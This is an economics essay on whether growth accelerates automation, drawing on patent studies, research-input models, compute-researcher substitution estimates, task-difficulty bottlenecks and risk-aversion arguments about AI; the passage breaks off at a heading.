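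New tasks complete the correction in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which assumes that people have an advantage over machines in new, more complex work. When automation outpaces the creation of such work, inventors create more of it until demand for labour recovers, so the two stay in step in the long run. The paper offers some evidence that new work matters for employment. In US data from 1980 to 2008, employment grew about 0.44% faster in occupations where the share of new kinds of job was one percentage point higher at the start of a decade.

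The correction has limits. If automation technologies become permanently easier to invent, the economy may automate for a long period before settling with machines doing a larger share of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that firms automate more than is best for society because some workers earn more than the minimum they would accept for the job. A firm that replaces these workers saves that extra pay, but this doesn't save society any resources.

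Ray and Mookherjee object to a later version of this theory because it lets technical progress improve only human labour, which gives people a built-in advantage. When they allow inventors to improve human labour, machines and robots equally easily, progress never favours labour enough to stop its share of income from falling.

Whether automation encourages or discourages further automation depends on how wages change relative to the yearly cost of machines. In the short run, capital is scarce and a burst of automation can raise interest rates. If people then save more, interest rates come back down. Automation also makes the economy more productive, which increases demand for workers in the tasks they still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this effect is stronger in the long run if capital accumulation keeps interest rates constant. Automation is likely to keep discouraging further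 automation only if people keep finding valuable new tasks that they do better than machines. If robots can build robots and also do most new tasks, the discouraging effect should be weak.

The same change can discourage automation at first and encourage it later. Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Factor Shares, and Growth in the Era of Population Aging*, studies what happens when people expect to live longer. At first they work more, which lowers wages and discourages automation. They also save more, and over time the added capital raises wages and encourages automation.

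Cheaper machines have a clearer effect in Irmen's model. They make automation more attractive directly, and they also increase demand for labour, which raises wages. Equipment and other investment goods have become cheaper relative to other goods since the 1960s, slowly until about 1980 and faster since then. Better ways of making machines probably account for much of this decline, so it shouldn't all be attributed to economic growth.

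### What patents show about wages

A simple comparison of countries can't show whether high wages cause automation, because automation also affects wages. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying companies that invent machines and sell them abroad. Such a company has a reason to invent labour-saving machines when wages rise in its customers' countries, but its inventions have little influence on those wages.

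To find automation patents, the researchers searched the text of European machinery patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", then identified the technical categories in which those terms were common. They counted every patent in these categories as automation, whatever its own wording. A single patent's wording is unreliable, partly because inventors describe similar machines in different ways. As a check, they found that US industries using more automation-intensive equipment had a relative decline in routine work.

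They then estimated the wages that each company's customers paid. They used where the company had patented machinery before the study period as a guide to its markets, and combined this with labour costs in 41 countries. An earlier version of the study, *Automating Labor* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of two German companies, one of which sells more to the United States. If low-skill wages rise there, that company should increase its automation patents more than the other.

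The final sample runs from 1997 to 2011 and covers 3,236 companies, which produced just over half of the world's automation inventions in machinery. The comparison allows two years for wages to affect patents. It also controls for permanent differences between companies and for anything that affects a whole industry or a company's home country in a given year.

Companies filed 2% to 5% more automation patents when their customers' low-skill labour costs rose 1%. Their patenting of other machinery didn't change, which suggests that the cause was wages, not a general increase in demand for machines. The 2020 version of the study estimated 2% to 4%, and found that the effect grows over time because inventors learn from others nearby.

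Changes in government policy had similar effects. Higher minimum wages were associated with more automation patents. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 increased the supply of labour and reduced its cost, especially for low-skill workers. Foreign companies that relied more on the German market then produced fewer automation inventions than those that relied on it less.

These estimates imply that 2% annual growth in low-skill wages alone would bring 4% to 10% more automation patents each year. But Hémous and colleagues also found that higher wages for high-skill workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount, presumably because automated equipment requires skilled operators. Economic growth usually raises both groups' wages. If both rise by the same percentage, growth has little net effect on automation patents.

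In the United States, high-skill wages rose faster than low-skill wages for much of the period since 1980, which should have discouraged automation inventions according to these estimates. Yet Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that automation's share of machinery patents worldwide rose from 7.5% in 1994 to 18.9% in 2015. Something other than wages, such as cheaper computing, probably drove much of that increase.

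Like Acemoglu and Linn's work on drugs, the study removes most of the effect of incomes rising for everyone at once. It also counts inventions rather than the tasks that firms automate. A new type of robot may replace thousands of workers or none, and higher wages can lead firms to install existing machines without anyone filing a patent.

The results cover machinery, which accounts for about 18% of all patents, and the data end in 2011. Software that does the work of programmers or analysts could respond differently, because higher pay for skilled workers would increase both the saving from replacing them and the cost of developing the software. In *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, its announcement of the study, the University of Zurich says the researchers want more work on how high-skill wages affect technologies such as AI.

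## What a larger research budget buys

Somebody has to invent a machine or a program before a firm can use it, and a richer society has more money to pay for that research. But researchers also earn more in a richer society. If research needs only people, their rising pay can use up the whole increase in the budget.

Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on automation research and employs 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each. Income per person then doubles, and the country keeps spending the same fraction of its output on research, so the budget grows to $200 million. Researchers' pay also doubles, because a laboratory that still offered $100,000 would lose its staff to other employers, so the country still has 1,000 researchers. In the identity *a* = *sY*/*c*, the cost per task *c* has risen as fast as output *Y*, so the pace of automation *a* stays the same.

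### Research that uses labour and research that uses goods

Growth theorists usually make one of two assumptions about what goes into research. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991) used both in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, which asked whether two similar economies would grow faster if they exchanged more goods and ideas. In one version, research needs only skilled people, who build on existing knowledge. In the other, known as the "lab equipment" model, research uses people and machines in the same way as the production of ordinary goods, so society can turn output into research at a fixed rate.

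If research needs only people, the country's income drops out of the calculation:

number of researchers = workforce × research share of output ÷ labour's share of output

If labour receives 60% of output, the country spends 3% of output on research, and researchers earn the average wage, then 5% of its workers are researchers. If researchers earn twice the average, the share is 2.5%. Neither share depends on how rich the country is.

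In the lab equipment model, an economy with twice the output can buy twice the research. Wages rise in this model too, but research workers and the people who make their equipment become more productive at the same rate as everyone else. A unit of research therefore costs the same amount of goods as before, so rising wages don't offset any of the wealth effect.

Under the labour-based assumption, research output can still rise or fall, but not because of the larger budget. The same 1,000 people may discover more than their predecessors because they know more, or they may discover less because ideas have become harder to find.

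### More people or higher incomes

Population growth adds researchers under both assumptions. If the country in the example doubles its population while income per person stays the same, the $200 million budget pays for 2,000 researchers at $100,000 each. Growth in income per person adds no researchers, so it increases research only to the extent that research uses goods.

Suppose output grows 3% a year, with one percentage point from population growth and two from growth in income per person. Research that needs only people then grows 1% a year, while research produced the same way as ordinary goods grows 3%.

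A society can still increase the number of researchers by spending a larger share of its output on them, which raises the investment share in the identity. If it increases spending quickly, some of the money will probably go into higher pay, because training new researchers takes years. A rich country can also hire researchers in poorer countries where pay is lower, but this doesn't help if incomes rise everywhere.

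A single company or industry doesn't face the same limit. An AI company with twice the budget can hire nearly twice as many people away from other work, because it is too small to change wages across the economy. Its growth is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the whole economy became richer.

### Adjusting the budget for prices

Most research uses both people and equipment, so its cost depends on the prices of both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how AI could speed up its own development, give a formula for this:

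growth of research effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

Input price growth is the average growth in the prices of staff, equipment and anything else the research uses, weighted by each input's share of spending. Spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so subtracting price growth from spending growth leaves the growth in quantities. Research effort is the weighted total of those quantities.

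The weights are valid if research organisations minimise their costs, so that the last dollar spent on staff adds as much research as the last dollar spent on equipment. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if organisations misjudge this, the shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth.

Suppose a laboratory has an annual budget of $100 million and spends half on 500 researchers and half on 500 machines, each costing $100,000 a year. Its budget then doubles, and so do wages. If it still splits its spending equally, it spends $100 million on researchers, which pays for only 500, and $100 million on machines, which pays for 1,000. If researchers and machines have equal weights, effort rises by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.41. If the price of machines also halves, the laboratory can afford 2,000 of them, and effort doubles without any more researchers.

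For a whole society that spends a constant share of output on research, the formula becomes:

growth of research effort = population growth + equipment share × (growth of income per person + yearly fall in equipment prices)

This version assumes that researchers' pay rises in line with income per person. Equipment's share of research spending is then the elasticity of research effort with respect to income per person. A 1% rise in income per person increases research effort by only 0.1% if that share is a tenth, but by 0.67% if it is two-thirds. The argument that wealth speeds up automation is therefore stronger when equipment's share is larger.

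### How AI companies divide their budgets

AI research uses a lot of capital because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes large numbers of specialised chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and others that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. They also cite Josh You's estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, which would make most of this compute research equipment in the ordinary sense.

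Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, gives more recent figures. In 2025, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion, or about 53% of its operating costs as calculated from the revenue and operating loss in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

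Some of that compute serves customers rather than research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That internal use may include work other than research, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it allocates its compute.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion in stock-based pay for the half-year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. It had not yet counted another $2.9 billion for shares that employees had earned but would receive only if the company went public. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

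If average cash pay were $400,000 a year, which is a guess, salaries for all those employees would cost about $1.1 billion over six months. Adding both kinds of stock-based pay brings the total to about $6.2 billion. Compute would then account for about half of combined spending on research compute and staff, even if every employee were a researcher. If researchers received half of the pay, compute's share would be about two-thirds, which is roughly what Cottier's estimate suggests. Both calculations leave out some research costs, such as data.

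In the earlier example, population grows 1% a year and income per person grows 2%. With an equipment share of two-thirds, that society's AI research effort would grow by about 2.3% a year, compared with 1% if research needed only people. If the equipment share were still two-thirds and compute became 20% cheaper each year, effort would grow by about 19% a year, mostly because of the cheaper compute.

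Larger AI budgets can also push up the prices of what AI companies buy. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its reserved capacity, and this usually costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware. Its stock-based pay rose nearly eightfold in a year, from $286 million to $2.2 billion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If Anthropic's staff grew at a similar rate, much of the increase in stock-based pay was higher pay per person, probably because its shares had become more valuable. Paying the same researcher more doesn't buy more research unless it keeps them from leaving.

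Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index exists for AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not. They therefore estimate research effort from the quantities of its inputs. Staff numbers and the supply of AI chips have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that research effort has too. Because both inputs grow at the same rate, the estimate doesn't depend on how companies divide their budgets between them. The estimate excludes the use of AI systems as researchers, because there is little data on how much companies spend on it.

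### Whether compute can replace researchers

How companies split research spending between staff and compute can change as their prices change. If compute becomes much cheaper than staff, companies may run more experiments with fewer researchers. But if every experiment needs a researcher to design and interpret it, cheaper compute saves money without replacing anyone, and staff become a larger share of the budget.

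Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use 2% more compute per researcher. As compute gets cheaper, its share of the budget grows if the elasticity is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

Models of AI research make very different assumptions about this elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it to 1, but notes that if scientists were harder to replace, it might be best to invest more in them. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also gives capital and labour fixed weights, and measures labour by the number of people in AI-related occupations. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) leave researchers out of their main model, so progress in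 algorithms depends only on experimental compute and past progress. This is close to the lab equipment assumption, and they justify it by arguing that compute may be the main bottleneck. An appendix adds researchers with a fixed weight.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. They estimated how much more research compute per employee the companies used as a result, allowing for permanent differences between companies.

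In their basic model, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that compute can easily replace researchers. Their other model accounts for AI companies training ever larger models. If a new method has to work on the largest models, researchers may need to test it at close to that size, so each useful experiment takes more compute every year. The input that matters is then the number of such experiments a company can afford, and the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra experiments can't replace researchers at all.

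The table applies both results to the earlier laboratory, which initially splits its budget equally between researchers and equipment. In the middle three columns, the budget and wages double. The last column shows what happens if they double again after the price of equipment has halved and then stayed constant.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort if equipment prices stay constant | Effort if equipment prices halve | Equipment share after prices halve | Extra effort from the next doubling |
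|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 times | 1.60 times | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 2.00 times | 50% | 41% |
| 2.58 | 1.55 times | 2.76 times | 90% | 91% |

Once equipment is cheap, the wealth effect depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour. At an elasticity of 2.58, the laboratory spends nearly all its money on equipment, so doubling its budget nearly doubles its research. At zero, it spends 80% on people, whose pay rises with the budget. In that case, cheap equipment gives research a one-time boost but leaves it more dependent on labour.

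The second model poses another problem for the argument from wealth, because it changes the price of equipment as well as the elasticity. Compute gets cheaper, but Whitfill and Wu find that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the budget, researchers' pay and the cost of an experiment all doubled, the laboratory could afford no more research than before, even if it spent most of its money on equipment. Smaller experiments would cost less, but if they had to stay at, say, a thousandth of the size of the largest model, they would still become more expensive as models grew.

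Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two estimates may be based on different definitions of training. A wrong ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time. The second model is especially vulnerable to such a change because a fixed ratio means the number of frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

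The basic result also depends on how the researchers measure the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, so compute's share of the budget would shrink as compute got cheaper. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives an estimate of 1.49, which is too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. The second model gives values near or below zero in all these checks. If the basic model were right, accounting for the size of the largest AI models would make no difference, so the two models shouldn't disagree this much.

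Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise treats a compute bottleneck as a possibility, and leaves the different uses of compute to future research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both.

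## Harder tasks, bottlenecks and changing demand

Extra research money automates fewer tasks if the remaining tasks are harder than the earlier ones. Companies tend to automate the easy tasks first. A two-legged robot needs far more processing power to walk over rough ground than a computer needs to add up a column of figures. As the easy tasks run out, the cost per task *c* in the identity *a* = *sY*/*c* rises, possibly faster than output *Y*.

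### How many hard tasks remain

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to do each one. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and assume that the list of tasks never changes. On this view, a new job like writing prompts for AI systems only combines old tasks in a new way. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and people must do the rest. That level rises by a constant percentage each year.

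Suppose the frontier rises 3% a year, as it might if a society spent a fixed share of its growing output on compute and the price of compute stayed constant. The effect on automation then depends on how many tasks lie at each level above the frontier.

| Tasks above the frontier | Effect of 3% frontier growth |
|---|---|
| The same number for every extra unit of compute | The pace grows 3% a year |
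| The same number for every doubling of compute | The pace stays constant |
| Every doubling of compute leaves the same fraction still to automate | The automation rate stays constant and the pace falls |

The simple argument that wealth speeds up automation is correct only in the first row. In the last row, task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, with a long tail of very hard tasks. If the frontier has to quadruple to halve the number of remaining tasks, that takes about 47 years at 3% growth. At the pace of Moore's Law, with chip performance doubling about every two years, it would take four years. Korinek and Suh report that the compute in leading AI systems was doubling roughly every six months, a pace that would halve the remaining tasks in one year.

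Korinek and Suh use the Pareto distribution for their "business as usual" scenario, in which output and wages grow about as fast as they did in advanced countries over the past century. Their other main scenarios assume that tasks have a maximum complexity, because the human brain has finite computing capacity. Automation then reaches the last task in 20 years or in five, a range they took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Output grows about ten times faster than under business as usual, and wages collapse as machines approach the last task. They also consider a mixed case, in which AI quickly automates many office tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains.

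Nobody has measured the true distribution, so the choice between these scenarios is mostly a guess. In the model, the frontier also rises at a preset rate, however much society spends. The model can show how harder tasks change the wealth effect, but not how much growth contributes to automation.

### Research that takes more effort

Raising the frontier takes research, and a given amount of research has been producing less progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compare improvements in technology with the number of researchers behind them. They estimate, in a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. They also find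 that maintaining Moore's Law for computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, well above the 3% growth of output. The gap is larger if research needs only people. With population growth of 1%, a society that spent 3% of its output on research would need to spend about 26% after 50 years.

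These figures describe percentage improvements, which can be misleading. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip added a few thousand in the early 1970s and adds billions now. Each doubling now takes far more researchers, but each extra transistor costs far less. If tasks are evenly spread by the compute they need, the relevant cost is that of an extra unit of computing power, so automation could get cheaper even while research productivity falls. If the distribution has a long tail, each halving of the number of remaining tasks requires the same percentage improvement as the last, and Bloom and colleagues' results imply that each improvement will take more research than the one before.

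### How manual tasks limit output

The tasks that people still do can also hold back growth. Suppose a clinic's staff spend one hour reading each patient's scans and one hour treating the patient. With 100 hours of staff time a day, the clinic treats 50 patients. If software takes over the scans and the staff who read them can also treat patients, the clinic treats 100. Better scan software can't raise that number further, because treatment already takes up all the staff's time. If the scan readers can't treat patients, the clinic still treats only 50 a day, however good the software is.

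Economists call treatment a bottleneck or "weak link" here. In most work, people can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, but only partly. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

Here *s* is the share of output currently spent on those tasks, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so with their preferred *σ* of 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited machine labour for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under a fifth. The result is very sensitive to *σ*. Automating cognitive work would raise output by 50% if *σ* were 0.5, and would more than triple it if *σ* were 0.75.

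The formula leaves out the people machines replace, like the scan readers who can't treat patients. If all cognitive workers moved to other jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at a *σ* of 0.3 would be about 48%. The real gain is probably between the formula's figure and 48%, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

There is decent evidence that *σ* is below 1. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper limits for *σ* because they include the effect of automating new tasks. Trends in computing also suggest that *σ* is below 1. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have bought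 so much more of it that its share rose.

Bottlenecks reduce the extra output that could pay for automation, but they also make automating the bottleneck more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that partial automation can raise workers' income because it increases the value of the tasks they still do. Radiologists may be an example. Jones (2026) notes in the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Their higher pay gives companies more reason to automate the rest of the job. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be profitable only if a company automates several tasks at once, so it can come in bursts even when the technology improves smoothly.

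### Seventy years of automation in the United States

If growth speeds up automation, the effect should be visible in the United States, where output has grown about ninefold since 1950. Jones and Tonetti's record of automated tasks provides the most direct test available.

They used the language model Deep Research to estimate, at roughly ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task machines did. The automated share for each year is the unweighted average across the listed tasks, so a minor task counts as much as a major one.

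Automation is very important for growth in these data, but the gain comes after the switch to a machine. A company switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The machine then keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. The private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra capital and labour don't explain. With a *σ* of 0.1 instead of 0.3, it would have lost at least 57%.

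Automation contributed a great deal to growth, but growth doesn't seem to have sped up automation. The pace more than halved between 1950–1975 and 2000–2023, while the automation rate hardly changed. If the pace had risen in line with output, businesses would have automated the whole list before 2000.

These figures also roughly indicate how much harder the tasks became. At 3% growth, output would have more than quadrupled between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one, while the pace fell by 56%. If businesses spent a constant share of output on automation, the cost per task must have risen about tenfold after inflation, or nearly 5% a year. Korinek and Suh's long tail of hard tasks would produce this pattern, because it gives a steady automation rate and a falling pace.

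The automation rate didn't clearly rise either, and it is a fairer test than the pace because the list never gets longer. The main exception is software publishing, where the rate increased substantially between 1987 and 2017. The pace roughly doubled after 1986 in Hémous and Olsen's fitted model, but they count a growing range of products and infer automation from wages instead of observing it.

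### Whether to trust a language model's estimates

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti warn that the use of ChatGPT is the key "weak link" in their results. They considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, but decided that it would take too long and that different people would judge tasks inconsistently. They plan to run the queries many times to find out how much the answers vary, but the March version still has no margins of error.

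The published instructions are also a little careless. The ones for car manufacturing ask the model to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably because someone reused the agriculture instructions. The paper describes a list of 150 tasks, but the instructions ask for 100. The instructions also tell the model not to overlook tasks that machines now do completely, such as painting car bodies. That may have put too many automated tasks on the list, which would exaggerate how much automation took place.

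The main conclusions depend heavily on these judgments. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, the lower limit for software would be low enough that people could have improved faster than machines. Between January and March, Jones and Tonetti reduced their estimate of machines' advantage from at least 5 percentage points a year to at least 3.

The finding about speed is more robust. If the model exaggerated automation equally in every period, the pace would still have fallen and the automation rate would still have been steady. Errors in the model's estimates could hide a real acceleration only if they overstated early automation or understated recent automation. They might understate recent automation, because old factory machines have a long written history and recent changes in office work don't. Having historians check even a few dozen tasks would help a lot.

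### Growth that stops automation from slowing down

Jones and Tonetti also build a model of how automation responds to growth. Society spends a fixed share of its output on research, as in the wealth effect. Research produces ideas, which improve machines faster than they improve people. Each task suits machines less than the one before, and a company automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.

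When machines already do most tasks and the economy grows steadily, the model implies that:

automation rate = (growth of machines' advantage over people + growth of capital per worker) ÷ *μ*

Capital per worker is in the formula because more of it makes labour more expensive relative to machines. The number *μ* measures how quickly tasks get harder. Jones and Tonetti set it at 3.46, so each time the share of tasks that people do falls by 1%, the next task suits machines about 3.5% less. Machines' advantage grows 3.6% a year and capital per worker about 2%, which gives an automation rate of about 1.6%, close to the rate in their historical data.

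Everything in this formula is a growth rate, so a country doesn't automate a larger fraction of its remaining tasks each year just because it is rich. In this model, growth mostly keeps automation from slowing down. Following Bloom and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti assume that research spending must grow 3% a year for the stock of ideas to grow 1%. If total output, and therefore the research budget, suddenly stopped growing, the automation rate would fall at once from 1.6% to about 1%, because labour would no longer be getting more expensive. It would then halve over the next 33 years as ideas became harder to find.

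Automation speeds up slightly in their simulation, because better machines raise output and some of that output pays for more research. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the January version, income per person was 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. The March version reduces the 2060 gain to 13%, and the 2040 gain appears from a chart to be about 3%. Jones's slides from May appear to show gains of 4% for 2040 and 15% for 2060.

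Even with this acceleration, the number of tasks automated each year would keep falling. If the automation rate rose to 2% immediately, people would do only about 7% of the tasks on the list by 2075. Society would then automate about 0.13% of the list each year, a third of the pace in 2000–2023.

If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. It eventually becomes explosive unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard these two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

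Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the importance economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, disputes whether the historical trend still applies. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. He expects robots that can do most human work by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy, so the shortage of human labour would no longer matter.

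He is right that the data can't rule this out. If one general-purpose system can learn thousands of tasks, the next task may be no harder than the last, and *μ* would be much smaller than it was for single-purpose machines. But his date for the robots is a prediction, and most of the evidence he cites comes from tests of cognitive work.

### Automation that depends on data

AI systems also need examples of a task before they can do it well. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) treat this data as a by-product of ordinary production. People who do a task, such as driving a car or handling a legal case, therefore help to train the machines that replace them.

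This gives a larger economy another advantage, because it generates more data each year. But the advantage is small if data has diminishing returns. In the model, a machine's productivity at a task rises with the amount of data raised to the power *η*, which is between 0 and 1. In the simulations, *η* is 0.2, so doubling the data makes a machine only about 15% more productive.

Farboodi and her co-authors first suppose that the stock of machines is fixed and that data from one task doesn't help with any other. Provided tasks aren't too easy to substitute for each other, machines eventually take over almost everything, but the last part takes extremely long. The share of tasks that people do declines as a power law:

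share of tasks done by people ∝ time^(−*η*/(1−*η*))

With an *η* of 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so elapsed time has to increase sixteenfold for the share of tasks people still do to halve. If people still did 4% of tasks after 20 years, they would do 2% after 320 years and 1% after 5,120. At a constant automation rate of 1.7%, the share would halve every 41 years. But in one of the paper's simulations, the pace stays roughly constant until machines do about 95% of tasks, then drops off.

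Data that is useful for several tasks can speed up automation, which may then spread from one task to similar ones. Tasks that resemble few others may be automated much later. Companies can also pay for data directly, as AI developers do when they hire lawyers and doctors to label examples. A richer society can afford to buy more data, an effect the main model leaves out.

The power law describes the effect of data alone, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. When Farboodi and colleagues also account for the machines that growing economies add each year, growth becomes explosive instead of tapering off. They also assume that a machine's economic productivity rises in step with the fall in its error rate on the data, which they call a substantial assumption.

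### What richer people want to buy

People may also prefer that humans do some tasks even when machines could. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. Jones suggests that people may come to value experiences that involve other people, such as art, music and sport. If richer customers spend more of their income this way, a growing part of the economy will be closed to automation at any price, and companies will probably invest a smaller share of output in automation.

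Whether that happens depends on how much people are willing to pay. Suppose people spend $20 of every $100 on services they want a person to provide. Machines then increase the output of everything else tenfold, from $80 to $800, while the hours people can work stay the same.

| Price of an hour of human service, relative to other goods | Spending on human services | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
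| Unchanged | $20 | 2% |
| 5 times higher | $100 | 11% |
| 10 times higher | $200 | 20% |
| 20 times higher | $400 | 33% |

Human services keep their share only if customers will pay ten times as much for them. That is possible, since people still buy live music and private tuition even though both have become much more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Korinek and Suh find that enough nostalgic jobs could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything.

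Philip Trammell, the economist who co-wrote the survey of growth under transformative AI, replies that labour's share of income will probably still fall towards zero. One reason to agree is that labour keeps its share only if the price people will pay for human services keeps up with machine output indefinitely, even as machines offer ever better and more varied alternatives. If spending on human services grew one percentage point a year more slowly than total spending, its share would halve about every 69 years. Many people could still have well-paid jobs, because a small share of an enormous output can be a large sum.

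The pace of automation depends on which tasks people want to keep for themselves. A preference for human priests doesn't stop a company from automating its warehouse. But a requirement that a person approve every medical treatment or court decision could slow a much wider range of work, because other tasks depend on those approvals.

### Why richer societies may be more cautious

A richer society may also be less willing to take risks for further growth. Charles Jones makes this argument in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where he considers how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. As people get richer, each doubling of income may improve their lives less than the one before, and they have more to lose if they die.

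Suppose that life at today's income is worth 10 units of wellbeing and that doubling everyone's income would add 1. A society that cares only about average wellbeing would accept a risk of death of up to 1/11, or about 9%, for that doubling. The table shows the risk it would accept for later doublings.

| Doubling of income | Greatest acceptable risk if every doubling adds 1 unit | Greatest acceptable risk if each adds half as much as the last |
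|---|---|---|
| First | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Second | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Third | 7.7% | 2.1% |

Economists disagree about how quickly extra income loses its value, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The effect is also weaker if the technology saves lives as well as raising incomes. Even a very rich society might reasonably accept some risk from AI that was likely to cure cancer.

In his slides, Jones estimates how much Americans should be willing to pay for safety. US policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removed the risk. He thinks spending at least $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify.

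Some of that money could come out of automation budgets. In the earlier example of an economy that spends 1% of its output on automation, moving a third of that spending to safety would cut the pace of automation by a third. The pace would fall once and could then grow with output again. Caution would cancel the wealth effect permanently only if society kept increasing the share of output it spent on safety, or delayed each new system for longer than the last.

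Weak links strengthen the case for caution. In the paper with the same title as his slides, Jones points out that they delay the large benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because someone who breaks one essential part of the financial system can do enormous damage. Companies don't bear most of this risk, so they have too little reason to slow down even if the public would like them to. Jones therefore raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and using the revenue to subsidise safety.

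## How much economic growth contributes to current AI progress

Economic growth accounts for only about 1% of current AI progress. Most of the rest comes from better algorithms and from AI companies spending a rising share of the economy's output, and cheaper chips contribute a smaller part. Growth's share might be 2% if larger budgets also speed up research on algorithms.

These figures measure AI progress by "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer doubles the training computation, and a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute quadruples. More effective compute makes AI more capable, but AI may not automate tasks at the same pace, because the remaining tasks may be harder.

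### Why logarithms

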